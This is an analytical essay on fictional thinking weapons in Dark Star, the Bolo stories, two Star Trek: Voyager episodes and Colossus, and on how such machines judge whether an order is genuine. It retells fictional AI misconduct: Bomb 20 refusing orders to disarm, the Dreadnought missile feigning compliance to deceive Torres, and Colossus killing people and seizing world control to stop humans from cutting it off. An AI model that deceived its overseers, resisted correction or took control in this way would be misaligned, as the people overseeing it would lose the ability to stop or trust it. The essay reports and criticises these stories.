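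The film makes fun of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick's solemn, expensive 1968 film about astronauts travelling to Jupiter on a spotless ship. The British Film Institute's appreciation *Why I love ... Dark Star* reports that Carpenter saw his film as the antithesis of Kubrick's future. On Carpenter's ship, the machines keep breaking down, and accidents have destroyed the sleeping quarters and all the toilet paper.

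The two films also differ on how a thinking machine becomes dangerous. Klaes (2017), in *‘Dark Star’ and Staring into the Cosmic Abyss*, traces the crimes of Kubrick's computer, HAL, to the officials who made it hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts, although it was programmed to report accurately. Bomb 20, the talking bomb in *Dark Star*, neither lies nor is lied to, and is dangerous because it intends to do what the crew told it to do.

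### The bomb that will not drop

The scoutship Dark Star flies ahead of human colonists and destroys unstable planets that might endanger them. In Carpenter and O'Bannon's screenplay, each of its bombs could vaporise only about twelve city blocks by itself, but in contact with a planet it starts a chain reaction that consumes the whole planet. The bombs can think and speak so that they can make decisions in a crisis. Before each drop, the crew use a key to lock a fail-safe mechanism that controls the bombs' judgement.

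The crew have been in space for twenty years but have aged only three, and they are bored. When Boiler reports a 95 per cent probability of sentient life in the Horsehead Nebula, Lieutenant Doolittle tells him to find something he can blow up instead. Doolittle doesn't seem to realise he already has a non-human intelligence in the bomb bay. Pinback is at least polite to it. He asks Bomb 19 if everything is all right, agrees on a detonation time and wishes it luck, and the bomb thanks him in the voice of a fussy civil servant. Neither of them mentions whether the bomb minds being destroyed, and it drops and destroys its target planet.

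The trouble with Bomb 20 starts with a fault in the communications laser that monitors the bomb bay. Talby, who spends his days in the observation dome, notices a malfunction and wants to trace it, but Doolittle says they will find out when it goes bad. Mission control on Earth has predicted that a vital system will fail and sent a message warning the crew not to adjust it by hand, but the message, ten years in transit, plays to an empty control room. During the next bomb run, after Doolittle has cut off his radio, Talby tries to adjust the laser by hand. A flash blinds him, he stumbles into the beam, and something explodes on the underside of the bomb.

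Pinback tries three times to drop Bomb 20, and each time it stays under the ship, armed. Doolittle orders it to disarm itself and return to the bay. It replies that it is programmed to detonate in fourteen and a half minutes and will do so. Pinback tells it that exploding there would be foolish and pointless and would kill the whole crew. He asks if it would consider waiting, and it says no. Boiler decides that the bomb doesn't understand, although it follows everything they say. Pinback has mostly given it reasons that matter to the crew, in whom it has no interest.

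In the released film, Bomb 20 has already come out of its bay twice by mistake. Klaes recounts that a bolt of energy damages the laser during an asteroid storm, and a false signal brings the bomb out. It goes back in when the ship's computer tells it that the order was a technical error. Later the crew's alien mascot, a beach ball with claws, escapes and damages the laser further, and the bomb comes out again. This time it objects that ignoring the signal runs counter to its programming, and it agrees to go back in only after announcing that it will not do so again. Carpenter filmed the storm and the alien later to bring the film up to feature length, which probably explains why the screenplay has neither incident.

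The two alarms show that the bomb will obey a recall order if it believes the sender, and that repeated errors have made it unwilling to keep doing so. A debate about phenomenology coaxes the bomb out of exploding only once, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes this as happening continually. During the two alarms, the computer corrects a particular mistake. By the time the crew turn to philosophy, there is no mistaken order to correct, because Pinback did tell the bomb to detonate.

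Doolittle asks Commander Powell for advice. Powell died when his seat short-circuited, but the crew keep him frozen, and he can still talk a little through a loudspeaker. He tells Doolittle to teach the bomb phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in conscious experience. With about six minutes left, Doolittle puts on a spacesuit and a jetpack and goes out to talk to the bomb.

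### Doolittle's argument

Doolittle asks the bomb if it is willing to consider a few ideas, and it says that it is always receptive to suggestions. He asks how it knows that it exists. It calls this intuitively obvious and then, when he wants something better than intuition, offers "I think, therefore I am." It knows that other things exist because its sensors reveal them. Doolittle's argument, which he makes mostly through questions, runs as follows:

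1. The bomb knows the outside world only through its sensors, which send electrical impulses to its computing centre.
2. Those impulses may not match anything outside, so sensor data may be false.
3. The bomb's memory of Pinback's order is more data of this kind, so it has no proof that he gave the order.
4. It can explode only once.
5. It should not use its only explosion on data that it can't prove to be correct.

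So it should not explode now.

The bomb enjoys the discussion and says it wishes it had more time, but it has to detonate in seventy-five seconds. It also raises two good objections. The first is that it remembers the order to detonate. When Doolittle dismisses that memory as mere impulses, it answers that it then has no proof he is telling it any of this. He replies that this is beside the point, because the concepts are valid wherever they come from.

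The reply is a sound defence of the argument. Somebody who dreams a proof in geometry can check it after waking up, even though the teacher in the dream never existed. But Doolittle has saved his argument by giving up his own standing as a witness, so the bomb can accept every step of his reasoning and still have no grounds for thinking that he exists.

With nine seconds left, the bomb objects that it has no proof that the order was *false* data. Doolittle retorts that it has no proof that the data was correct. The two doubts are equally strong, but the bomb can explode only once, which settles the argument in favor of waiting. It can still explode later if it waits by mistake, but it can't undo a mistaken explosion. After a long pause, it tells Doolittle that it must think further and raises itself back into the ship.

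In the screenplay, the other two, Boiler and Pinback, spend the last minute slapping each other and hunting for the lost fail-safe key, which Boiler thinks would stop the bomb. In the released film, according to Klaes, Boiler wants to shoot away the pins that hold the bomb, and Pinback fights him for the rifle, expecting him to hit the bomb instead.

### Why the argument works and then fails

Doolittle succeeds where Pinback failed because he appeals to something the bomb already cares about, which is doing its one job properly. He asks whether it would want to explode on the basis of false data, and it says of course not. He has given it a reason to think it might be about to do its job badly, without asking it to value the crew's lives or give up exploding.

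But Doolittle has argued only for a delay, and his own premises undermine that case. Suppose the bomb thinks the order is as likely to be false as genuine. Exploding now carries an even chance of wasting its only explosion, while waiting to find out loses only a little time. Waiting is clearly better, but only if the bomb might learn whether the order is genuine. Doolittle has told it that all its data is open to the same doubt, so nothing its sensors pick up tomorrow will be more trustworthy than the order was today. The chances will still be even, and the bomb will have gained nothing by waiting.

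Soon afterward, Pinback tells the bomb to prepare for new orders. It replies, "You are false data," and says it will ignore him because false data can only distract it. The doubt that kept it from obeying the order to detonate also keeps it from obeying the order to disarm. Unlike the bombers' radios in *Dr. Strangelove*, which accept messages with the right prefix, the bomb no longer accepts messages from anyone.

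The bomb has also made a mistake in logic. Doolittle showed that its data *might* be false, and it has concluded that the data *is* false. If it had stayed in doubt, it would have had some reason to listen to Pinback, since he might be real and might know something. It then declares that it is the only thing that exists, a view philosophers call solipsism. Nothing in Doolittle's argument supports this, but the bomb is poorly placed to notice because it has agreed to distrust everything outside itself.

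Pinback tells the bomb to snap out of it. It recites a version of the opening of Genesis, in which there was darkness, "without form and void", and "in addition to the darkness there was also me". It says that it moved upon the face of the darkness and saw that it was alone. After a pause it says "Let there be light", and the screen goes white.

The bomb sees only that it is alone and makes the light in response, whereas in the Bible God sees that the light is good. TCM's summary describes the bomb as thinking that it is God, which seems right. The idea follows naturally from solipsism, because if nothing else exists, anything new must come from the bomb, and the one thing it can make is an explosion. It can hardly be guilty of murder, because it believes there is nobody to kill.

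The bomb explodes even though it no longer believes in the order, because it still believes that exploding is its one purpose in life, as it had told Doolittle. This belief did not come from its sensors. The bomb seemed to find its purpose within itself, as it had found its own existence. Doolittle never questioned that purpose, and his argument depended on the bomb's wish to explode correctly. He persuaded it that it should not explode on the basis of false data, and it follows that rule at the end because it explodes without relying on any data.

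The order had both directed the bomb and limited it, by setting a time and a target planet. Once the bomb stops believing in the order, it still wants to explode, but nothing determines when or where. Doolittle could have encouraged the bomb to doubt its purpose too. Its engineers presumably gave it that purpose, and its conviction that it exists to explode might be another set of electrical impulses. A purpose installed by someone else might still be the bomb's own, but the bomb never asks where its purpose came from.

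A more modest argument might have been safer. Doolittle could have told the bomb that it was still attached to the ship, that exploding there would leave the unstable planet untouched, and that the crew needed time to repair the release mechanism. All of this is true, and the bomb could have checked some of it. Most importantly, it would have given the bomb a reason to keep listening, much as later stories give a weapon evidence that its orders are out of date. But this might not have worked either. The bomb describes its purpose as exploding and doesn't mention planets, and in the released film it has already warned the computer that it won't go back again. Doolittle had only a few minutes left, so he can't be blamed much for using an argument that got the bomb back inside.

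Doolittle is not there to continue the discussion because he has gone after Talby. When Pinback opened the emergency airlock to let Doolittle back in, the rush of air blew Talby, who was still inside, into space without a jetpack. The bomb explodes and kills Pinback and Boiler. Powell tumbles past in a block of ice, asking what happened. The Phoenix Asteroids, a glowing cluster Talby has long hoped to see, carry him off to circle the universe. Doolittle stands on a piece of wreckage and surfs down into the atmosphere of the planet they came to destroy.

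### Cartesian doubt and phenomenology

Powell recommends phenomenology, but Doolittle's argument is much closer to that of René Descartes. In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes tried to doubt everything he could, to find out whether anything was certain. His senses had sometimes deceived him, he might be dreaming, and a powerful demon might be feeding him illusions. In Doolittle's argument, electrical impulses play the demon's role. But Descartes could not doubt that he existed, because doubting is thinking and somebody has to be doing it. This is the point of "I think, therefore I am", a line he had published four years earlier.

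Descartes went on to argue that God exists and is no deceiver, and that he could therefore trust what he perceived clearly, including the existence of a material world. Many philosophers find this second half of the project much less convincing than the first. Still, he meant the doubt to be temporary and never proposed to live by it. Before he began, he adopted rules of conduct for the meantime, such as obeying the laws of his country. Doolittle teaches the bomb to doubt but gives it neither interim rules nor an argument for trusting its perceptions again. The bomb then takes the role of God itself and destroys the ship.

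Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century, admired Descartes but had a different aim. He set aside the question of whether the world exists, a move he called the *epoché* or bracketing, so that he could describe how things appear to us. When I see a table, I see one side of it and take it to have others, and this is true of my experience whether or not the table exists. Husserl insisted that bracketing the world meant neither denying nor doubting it.

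A bomb that had properly learned phenomenology would have gone on hearing Pinback's voice instead of calling him false data and refusing to perceive him. It might have described in detail what it is like to hear a voice as giving an order. This would not necessarily have saved anyone, because bracketing is a method for studying experience, not for deciding what to do. The bomb could have finished its description and exploded on time. But Husserl also bracketed his beliefs about himself as a person in the world. A bomb that did the same would have had to set aside its belief that it was a bomb with a purpose, which was the one belief Doolittle did not question.

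Critics generally recognise that the scene uses Cartesian doubt. Klaes remembers seeing the film in the same term as an introductory philosophy course that began with the subject. Bomb 20 is already self-aware before the doubt begins, and is surprised to be asked if it exists because the answer seems so obvious. The doubt makes it lose its awareness of everybody else, so Screen Slate, a film website, is only half right to describe the bomb as becoming self-aware in a moment of Cartesian doubt.

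### Comedy, the Cold War and boredom

Most reviewers treat the conversation with the bomb as a very good joke. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days (2015) and BFI both call it the comic highlight of the film, and BFI adds that a talking explosive outsmarts Doolittle. Roger Ebert, who liked the film's wry, relaxed manner, sums up the strategy in his review as convincing the bomb that it has no evidence that the universe exists, so its instructions can't be valid. This explains why the bomb pauses, but leaves out that later instructions will be no more valid. The comedy depends on both points, because a polite conversation in which each remark follows fairly sensibly from the one before ends in disaster.

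Klaes reads the film as a satire on the Cold War and Vietnam. The crew are like soldiers working for distant authorities who care only about results, and they destroy worlds to clear the way for settlers. Mission control's message about Powell's death supports this reading, since it is ten years old and the officer who delivers it is cheerful and very pleased with everybody. But Bomb 20 fits the reading less well, because a satire on military obedience would more naturally end with the bomb exploding on orders. That nearly happens, but the bomb then stops taking orders from anyone, and the crew still die.

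Other critics think the film is mainly about boredom. TCM's article finds an atmosphere of "futility and ennui". Screen Slate cites the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought deep boredom makes people indifferent to everything, including themselves, and suggests that this is why Doolittle can face his death so casually. Boredom also explains the accident better than the Cold War does. Doolittle won't let Talby look for the fault, nobody is in the control room to hear the warning from Earth, and Doolittle switches off Talby's radio just when Talby has found the problem. The bomb is never bored, and apart from Talby it is the only character on the ship who takes much interest in ideas.

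Screen Slate also calls the film a parody of Philip K. Dick, whom O'Bannon greatly admired, and traces the frozen commander to Dick's novel *Ubik*. Being certain of what they are does not keep Olham, in Dick's "Impostor", or Bomb 20 from exploding. Olham trusts his false memories almost to the end, whereas Bomb 20 knows exactly what it is and explodes after learning to distrust its memories.

### Freddy, a bomb that everyone needs to explode

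The 1990 Japanese-American film *Solar Crisis* also sends a talking bomb into space. Scientists expect a huge solar flare to burn the Earth, and the crew of the spaceship Helios must drop the bomb, called Freddy, into the Sun at the right moment to divert the flare. TV Guide's *Solar Crisis* explains that a businessman named Teague doesn't believe in the flare and wants the mission to fail so that he can buy up the planet cheaply during the panic. Freddy has an artificial intelligence, and according to MUBI's *Solar Crisis*, the crew includes a human pilot as a backup in case it fails. Doolittle had to argue with a bomb that was determined to explode, but Freddy's explosion would save everybody on Earth, so the crew have no reason to talk him out of it. Neither summary mentions any reluctance on his part. Moria's *Solar Crisis (1990)* finds the ending impressive but unsatisfying, and likens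 it to that of *2001*, the film that Carpenter and O'Bannon had mocked.

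## Weapons still fighting a war that has ended: the Bolo tank and two Star Trek missiles

Bomb 20 in *Dark Star* ignores orders because a philosophical argument has made it distrust everything outside itself. A weapon can also reject a recall order for the ordinary military reason that an enemy might have faked it, and its makers may have taught it to expect such tricks. That caution is sensible during the war, but the weapon may still reject recall orders after the war ends, when they are genuine.

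### Laumer's loyal tanks

Keith Laumer, an American writer and former Air Force officer and diplomat, invented the Bolos, gigantic tanks that grow more intelligent with each new model. *Who Guards the Guards?* (Brown, 2016), a review of the collected stories, describes the early Bolos as General Motors products that can do little without an operator on board. By the Mark XX Model B, the tanks are self-aware and, as Kirkus Reviews noted in *BOLO by Keith Laumer*, act for "the honor of the regiment".

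Laumer wrote about a thinking Bolo first and invented its simpler predecessors later. In "Combat Unit" (1960), which the machine narrates, alien scientists experiment on a disabled Bolo and wake it up. This serious mistake upsets a long-standing balance of power between the aliens and the human race. Brown concludes from the story that a Bolo is never off duty, however badly damaged. The trait is welcome here because the aliens around the Bolo really are its enemies.

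Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would be useless in a tank, because the first forbids a robot to harm a human being. Brown points out that Laumer's engineers instead program their machines with military virtues such as honour, comradeship, bravery and dedication. The publisher of Laumer's *The Compleat Bolo* (1990) advertised the book with the old question of whether armed servants will turn on the people they serve. These virtues are a fairly good answer, since a loyal Bolo won't defect to the enemy or try to seize power.

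But a loyal machine can still fail to recognize its friends. Laumer had already used this problem in *The Night of the Trolls* (1963), a story about the early, unthinking Bolos. The line under the title introduces a machine that defends its place against enemies but "had forgotten it had friends". A self-aware Bolo can make the same mistake, and its courage and dedication then make it harder to stop.

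### "The Last Command"

Laumer's best-known story on this theme, "The Last Command", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in January 1967, according to BookBrainz's *The Last Command*. It is set more than seventy years after a great war that people have almost forgotten. The army had deactivated one damaged, highly radioactive Bolo and buried it deep underground. Nearby construction wakes the disoriented Bolo, which mistakes the local city for an enemy fortress and sets off to attack it.

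The Bolo has good reason to think it is under attack. It lost consciousness in a war, and the next thing it noticed was a violent disturbance in the ground around it. It knows nothing about what happened in between. Anyone who tries to block its way will seem to confirm the attack.

An elderly retired soldier, who commanded the Bolo tank when he was young, goes out to meet it. The tank stops because it recognises him and accepts his order, then turns away from the city. He goes with it, although the radiation will kill him.

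Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022) describes the old man as perhaps the only person who could persuade the Bolo to give up its mission. "Persuade" is slightly misleading, because a commander can stop a Bolo without changing its mind, whereas Doolittle had to give Bomb 20 a reason not to explode. The Bolo could still believe that the war was being fought and that the city was a fortress, since armies often break off attacks on real fortresses. This makes the old man's task much easier, because he has to establish who he is but doesn't have to explain seventy years of history to a machine about to open fire.

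Brown, a retired officer, thinks this may be the best of the Bolo stories. He reads it as a warning about machines with power over life and death, and as a demonstration that "courage can win the day". The old man needed courage to approach a radioactive tank in the middle of an attack, but the Bolo would have treated an equally brave construction worker as another enemy. The city survives because one person with the right history is still alive, lives close enough to help and is willing to die. Nobody arranged this, and if the builders had started work ten years later, there might have been no such person.

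The story appears in the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down*, whose editors, according to Short SF Reviews, saw it mainly as a portrait of a veteran and of a soldier's sense of duty. That portrait gives the story much of its emotional force, because the man and the machine are both left over from the same war and both still want to serve. Their sense of duty also put the city in danger, since a less devoted Bolo might have wondered why it had gone so long without orders.

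In "A Relic of War" (1969), an old Bolo called Bobby stands on a town green on a distant planet and chats with the townspeople. They think he is harmless and resist when a government man comes to disable him. Then an unexpected threat appears and, according to Brown, who doesn't give away the ending, everyone's view of the matter changes. The townspeople's evidence was weaker than they thought, because their years with Bobby had shown them only how he behaves in peacetime, and the government man was worried about what Bobby would do if he thought he saw an enemy.

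### What the safeguards cost in "Miles to Go"

After Laumer died in 1993, other authors continued the series. "Miles to Go" (1995), by the American novelist David Weber and collected in Weber (2005), describes in detail the safeguards in the early self-aware Bolos and the trouble they caused.

In the chapter that Baen Books put online, Weber explains that the first self-aware models had rather bloodthirsty personalities and that people feared them. The engineers therefore split each Bolo's mind into separate systems that joined only in combat. Outside combat, the machine had very little initiative, took everything literally and depended on humans for direction. Critics complained from the beginning that this wasted much of its potential, but their argument failed because a tank with that much firepower was so frightening.

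The safeguards usually worked, but they had serious drawbacks. A Bolo was fully awake only in battle, so it had to judge whether it was in one with a fraction of its intelligence. It had difficulty telling whether a person who entered its area was hostile or just unauthorized. As a Bolo aged, a worn-out circuit or a corrupted file could switch on its independence, and the only thing it knew how to do independently was fight. Dividing its mind was supposed to keep it from running amok, but made it more likely to do so in old age.

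Refitting the old Bolos would have been expensive, so the Dinochrome Brigade, the force they belong to, spent decades hunting down abandoned ones and burning out their command centres. The soldiers hated this duty. Captain Paul Merrit, the officer in Weber's story, thinks it feels like murder.

Merrit has come to the jungle planet Santa Cruz to take command of a forgotten Mark XXIII called Nike. Her last commander is long dead and left her on stand-by, and her files are nearly eighty years out of date. Weber follows her reasoning as she works out whether the visitor is an officer or a thief:

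1. Merrit's vehicle transmits an identification code that belongs to Commander Albright. Nike calculates that Albright would now be 124, so the pilot must be somebody else, who may have stolen the vehicle.
2. The vehicle is too lightly armed to hurt her. She decides not to shoot and watches it through cameras.
3. Merrit isn't in her personnel files and some of his uniform is the wrong colour. She reckons that nobody in those files is likely to be still serving, and that uniforms have probably changed.
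4. He enters the correct code for the door. She now puts the chance that headquarters has sent her a new commander at 62.74 per cent.
5. Inside, she aims a rifle at his head and asks who he is. She has him load his records through a secondary terminal, so that unchecked data can't reach her main computer.
6. The records are in order, and she stops aiming at him but keeps the rifle out.
7. She asks for her command phrase. He answers "Leonidas", and she accepts his orders.

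The visitor's name, uniform and vehicle code don't match Nike's files, and a simpler guard would fire. Nike considers which mismatches she should expect from a genuine visitor after eighty years, and gives him the chance to supply better evidence while she can still shoot him.

Merrit knows that an ordinary Mark XXIII couldn't do this. It would have destroyed him on arrival or waited for him to activate it. Nike is an experimental model with far more freedom to think. She can recognise a friend because her designers left out some of the restrictions meant to keep people safe from her.

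Bolos carry a last safeguard that erases the machine's mind if it refuses an authorised order. Nike refuses an order from a traitor who outranks Merrit, and the safeguard kills her. Her makers later change the conditions for using it. The blurb for Weber and Evans's 1995 anthology, *Bolos III*, describes a Bolo "driven over the edge" by the humans it protects, which makes her sound mad. She judges the officer correctly, but the safeguard checks only whether he has authority, not whether he is abusing it. With Nike's discretion, General Ripper's bomber crews in *Dr. Strangelove* could have refused his order to attack.

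### "Dreadnought": a friend who might be a prisoner

The television series *Star Trek: Voyager* follows a starship stranded about 70,000 light years from home. Its chief engineer, B'Elanna Torres, used to belong to the Maquis, a resistance movement fighting a military power called the Cardassians. In "Dreadnought" (1996), the crew finds a missile that the Cardassians built and fired at the Maquis. It had failed to explode, and Torres had reprogrammed it to attack a Cardassian fuel depot and given it a copy of her voice. The alien force that stranded *Voyager* also carried the missile across the galaxy, and it has mistaken an inhabited planet, Rakosa V, for its target.

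Torres goes aboard and explains the mistake. The missile seems to accept this and stands down, but it resumes its attack once she has returned to her ship. It has concluded that the enemy is using her, and it only pretended to agree.

Torres wrote the missile's program, knows its systems and has the same voice it uses. But all this would also be true if the Cardassians had captured her and forced her to call off the attack. Her expertise even counts against her, because the Cardassians would want to capture the person who reprogrammed the missile. The missile accepts that she is Torres but doubts that she is free, and a password couldn't prove that she is, since a prisoner could reveal it too.

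Torres's story is also hard to believe. She tells the missile that something moved it across most of the galaxy, and that it is about to attack strangers who have never heard of the Cardassians. Prisoners who say what their captors want are much more common than that. If she had been a prisoner, the missile's suspicion would have protected the Maquis from a serious trick. Unless the missile finds a way to check whether she is free, it can't trust the real Torres without also being willing to trust a captured one.

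The missile goes wrong in how it handles the theory after forming it. Pleading and technical detail both fit a clever deception, and so does *Voyager*'s attempt to destroy the missile, since an enemy would try force when trickery failed. Almost anything Torres or her shipmates do strengthens the missile's belief that it is right, and it never seems to ask what it would expect to see if it were wrong.

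The attack on the missile fails and leaves *Voyager* damaged. Torres goes back aboard, and the missile cuts off her life support. She wakes its original Cardassian program, which competes with hers for control and gains her some time, while Captain Janeway prepares to blow up *Voyager* in the missile's path. Torres breaks through to the warhead with a hand weapon and detonates it before the missile reaches the planet. Her shipmates beam her out in time.

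Dreadnought has a great deal of operational autonomy. It chooses whom to trust, when to lie and how to defend itself, and its lie gets an intruder with expert knowledge to leave quietly. But these are all decisions about how to reach a target. It shows no self-government, since it never considers whether it should attack and never agrees to stop. The crew save the planet by destroying it.

The episode doesn't show whether the missile could have decided otherwise, because Torres mostly disputes its facts. If she had convinced it, it would have called off this attack as an error, saving the people of Rakosa V, but presumably it would still have wanted to destroy the fuel depot. The missile is too suspicious to believe her, largely because she built her own suspicion into it when she was a guerrilla with good reason to expect traps.

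### "Warhead": a recall order with the right code

"Warhead" (1999) repeats much of this plot three seasons later. *Voyager* again meets a stray sentient missile that mistakes the truth for an enemy trick, but this one doesn't know what it is.

Harry Kim, a young officer in charge of the night shift, answers a distress call and finds a machine half buried on a planet. The ship's Doctor, an artificial intelligence with a holographic body, can understand its signals. The machine has lost its memory and believes it is an injured living being. Kim feels sorry for it and has it brought aboard. The crew then discovers it is an enormous bomb. When they try to separate its mind from the explosive, it takes over the Doctor's program and body, remembers its mission and orders the ship to carry it to its target. It holds Kim and Torres hostage and threatens to explode if anyone interferes.

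Olham in "Impostor" also believes that he is a person, but he explodes as soon as he learns the truth. This missile learns what it is while there is still time to talk, and it first reacts by going back to being a weapon. Kim can appeal to the fact that it was frightened and needed help a few hours earlier.

He appeals to the missile's compassion, asking it to think of the people it is going to kill. He tells it that a mind that can suffer and ask for help doesn't have to do everything its makers designed it for. He also offers evidence from its recovered memory, a message with the proper confirmation code in which its commanders tell it that the launch was a mistake, the war is over and it must stand down.

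At first neither argument persuades the missile. It regards mercy towards the enemy as a failure of duty, and it dismisses the recall order as a forgery by an enemy who has obtained the code. A forgery is possible, and the missile has some reason to distrust the crew, who have already tried to disable it with a trick.

The missile gives up the attack because of the evidence. It wants to carry out its commanders' orders, so once it accepts that the recall is genuine, it obeys by standing down. It can stop without deciding that its mission was wrong or that its makers had no right to send it. Compassion alone would have required it to disobey what it still believed was a lawful command in a war for its people's survival, which would be a lot to ask even of a soldier.

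Kim's appeal may still have helped the missile look at the evidence fairly. A missile that cares whether it kills the wrong people has a reason to check a message before it attacks, even if the message would spoil its mission. But the appeal can't show that the code is authentic, and even a very compassionate missile might have attacked if it believed that the enemy would otherwise destroy its home.

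The ending makes the difference between the two arguments clearer. Some thirty identical missiles, launched by the same mistake, are on their way to the target and won't turn back. The convinced missile leaves the Doctor's body, returns to its own, joins the others and explodes among them, as the robot in *The Iron Giant* later sacrifices itself against a single missile. The recall order required it only to stand down, not to destroy itself to stop the others.

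This is the best evidence in either episode that one of these weapons governs itself. Nobody ordered the sacrifice, and the missile could have considered its part finished when it disarmed. A sceptic could reply that it was still serving its commanders, who wanted every missile stopped and whose message had failed to stop the others. It also exploded, as it was built to do. But it chose the time, the place and the victims, and it did so to save people it had been determined to kill that same day.

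The missile's change of mind is less convincing. It had plausibly objected that the enemy might have stolen the code, and Kim's insistence that the code is correct doesn't answer this, because a stolen code would also be correct. The missile needed some reason to think the enemy didn't have the code, but the script moves from suspicion to trust rather quickly. "Dreadnought" is more careful here, since Torres never finds evidence that the missile couldn't explain away.

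### How each machine could know that the order is genuine

A weapon can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a recall order is genuine. It starts with estimated odds that the order is genuine, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence would be with a genuine order than with a false one. This gives the new odds. A made-up example can show how the cases differ.

A correct code is weaker evidence that a recall order is genuine when the enemy is good at stealing codes. Suppose that a weapon gives an order one chance in a hundred of being genuine, which is odds of 1 to 99, and the order comes with a code that headquarters would always have. If an enemy would have only one chance in a thousand of possessing the code, the code multiplies the odds by 1,000, and the order is about 91 per cent likely to be genuine. If the enemy would have the code half the time, the code only doubles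 the odds, and the probability rises to about 2 per cent.

The missile in "Warhead" is arguing about that ratio. Checking the code again doesn't help, because nobody disputes that it is right. The missile would need to learn whether the enemy could have had the code, for example by finding out that headquarters changed it shortly before sending the message. It could also look for signs of peace that would be hard to fake, such as years without fighting along the border.

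For Dreadnought the ratio is about 1. A free Torres would tell it to stop, and so would a Torres whom the Cardassians had captured and forced to lie, so her request doesn't change the odds. Neither does anything else she knows or can do. The missile needs evidence that doesn't pass through her, and the best source is the stars, which the Cardassians couldn't rearrange to look as they do from 70,000 light years away. They might have tampered with the missile's sensors, so this wouldn't be perfect proof, but that would be a much more elaborate deception than taking a prisoner. The missile could also look for the fuel depot it is supposed to destroy.

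Nike does well because she collects several pieces of evidence, and the ratios multiply if the pieces are independent. But the door code and the command phrase both came from the same old dispatch, part of which had survived an enemy raid in the high-security records of a headquarters elsewhere. Anyone who copied that dispatch would have both, so the second code was weaker evidence than it seemed. His service record may be better evidence than she realises. It includes a court martial for striking a superior officer, which worries her, but a forger inventing a commander would probably have given him a cleaner past.

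The Bolo in "The Last Command" relies on recognising a man. His identity is harder to steal than a code, but seventy years change a face and a voice, and he could in principle be a prisoner, as Dreadnought imagines Torres to be. He has also retired, so his right to command the Bolo presumably ended long ago. Authentication has to cover entitlement as well as identity, and by that standard the Bolo should have ignored him. It saves the city by obeying an order that is sincere and correct but strictly invalid.

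To decide without being certain, each of these machines needs to compare the harm of stopping wrongly with the harm of attacking wrongly. If destroying an innocent planet is a thousand times worse than missing a fuel depot, Dreadnought should stop whenever the chance that Torres is right is above about one in a thousand. Even the suspicious weapon in the example, which initially put that chance at one in a hundred, would have to stop before it saw any code.

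A designer would hesitate to build that rule in, because the enemy could stop such a weapon with almost any message. The more readily the weapon holds back when in doubt, the more false messages it will get. Nike partly avoids this dilemma by delaying, keeping her rifle ready and asking for more information, instead of choosing between shooting and surrendering. A missile in flight has less opportunity to delay, but Dreadnought could have slowed down or circled while it looked at the stars.

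All these weapons carry on until they receive a genuine order to stop. Their makers could also have designed them to stop unless a genuine order to continue was renewed regularly. After the war nobody would renew the order, and the weapon would shut itself down without having to trust a stranger's account of the peace. The drawback is that an enemy could then disarm it by jamming its radio or destroying its headquarters, which might be the first target hit in a nuclear war.

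## Colossus and WarGames: computers that control the missiles

A government that fears losing its headquarters in a first strike could let a machine that no attack can reach decide whether to fire. In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the American government gives such a machine control of its entire nuclear arsenal. In *WarGames*, John Badham's 1983 film, the government puts a computer in charge of its missiles because too many silo officers failed to launch them in a drill.

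Both computers control missiles from outside the warheads. In *Dark Star*, Doolittle could tell Bomb 20 that it had only one explosion and shouldn't waste it, but a computer with a whole arsenal can fire a few missiles as a warning and still have others left.

### A machine that nobody can switch off

Joseph Sargent filmed the novel in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Its hero, Charles Forbin, has built Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat against intruders. Kirkus Reviews (1967) highlighted the boast that "no human being can touch Colossus" in its review of the novel. The President is glad to be rid of the responsibility, but Forbin has doubts.

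Colossus is sealed off from everyone so that no enemy can sabotage it. Its isolation also makes the threat to retaliate more believable, because nobody can call off the retaliation, as with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. But unlike that machine, Colossus can work out for itself what its task requires, and the moat keeps its makers out too.

SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes an assurance from the novel that Colossus feels no fear, hate or envy, and that "Above all it cannot act at all as long as there is no threat." This rules out launching a missile out of anger, but it lets Colossus decide what counts as a threat.

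### From a request to a world government

In the film, the demands and detonations come in this order:

1. Colossus reports that another system like it exists. The Soviet Union then admits to having built one, Guardian.
2. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The machines begin with simple multiplication, advance to mathematics that no human can follow, and settle on a language that nobody else can read.
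3. The American and Soviet leaders, afraid that the machines are trading secrets, cut the link. Both machines demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas.
4. The leaders restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other destroys the oil field and a nearby town.
5. Forbin secretly meets Guardian's designer, Kuprin. The machines order Forbin home and make Soviet agents kill Kuprin by threatening Moscow. Colossus then watches Forbin day and night.
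6. Programmers try to overload Colossus, and it has them shot. It also orders both countries to aim their missiles at the rest of the world. Technicians use the work as cover for replacing the detonators with fakes.
7. Colossus, which has noticed the fakes, announces in a worldwide broadcast that it is now in control. It blows up two missiles in their silos, one in each country, and kills thousands of people.
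8. It plans a still larger computer on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants will have to leave.

Jones's novel differs slightly. The machines intercept both of the first missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. The last punishment includes a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles.

### How preventing war becomes ruling the world

In the broadcast, quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, the computer says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." According to the magazine Strange Horizons, its reasoning is that humans start wars, so a machine that has to guarantee peace must control humans.

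Most of what Colossus does follows from its goal of preventing war. It can't prevent a war with the Soviet Union without knowing what Guardian, the Soviet computer, will do, so it needs the link between them. Cutting the link would restore two rival arsenals with no communication between them, so Colossus treats the cut as a threat. It treats sabotage as a threat too, because anyone who could disarm it could then start a war.

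Colossus prevents nuclear war by exploding nuclear weapons over people. It might defend this by saying that war needs two sides and there has been only one since it merged with Guardian, so the explosions are punishments rather than acts of war. Its makers wanted to prevent war mainly because war would kill people and might end their freedom. They gave Colossus the goal without those reasons, and it achieves the goal by killing people and taking away their freedom.

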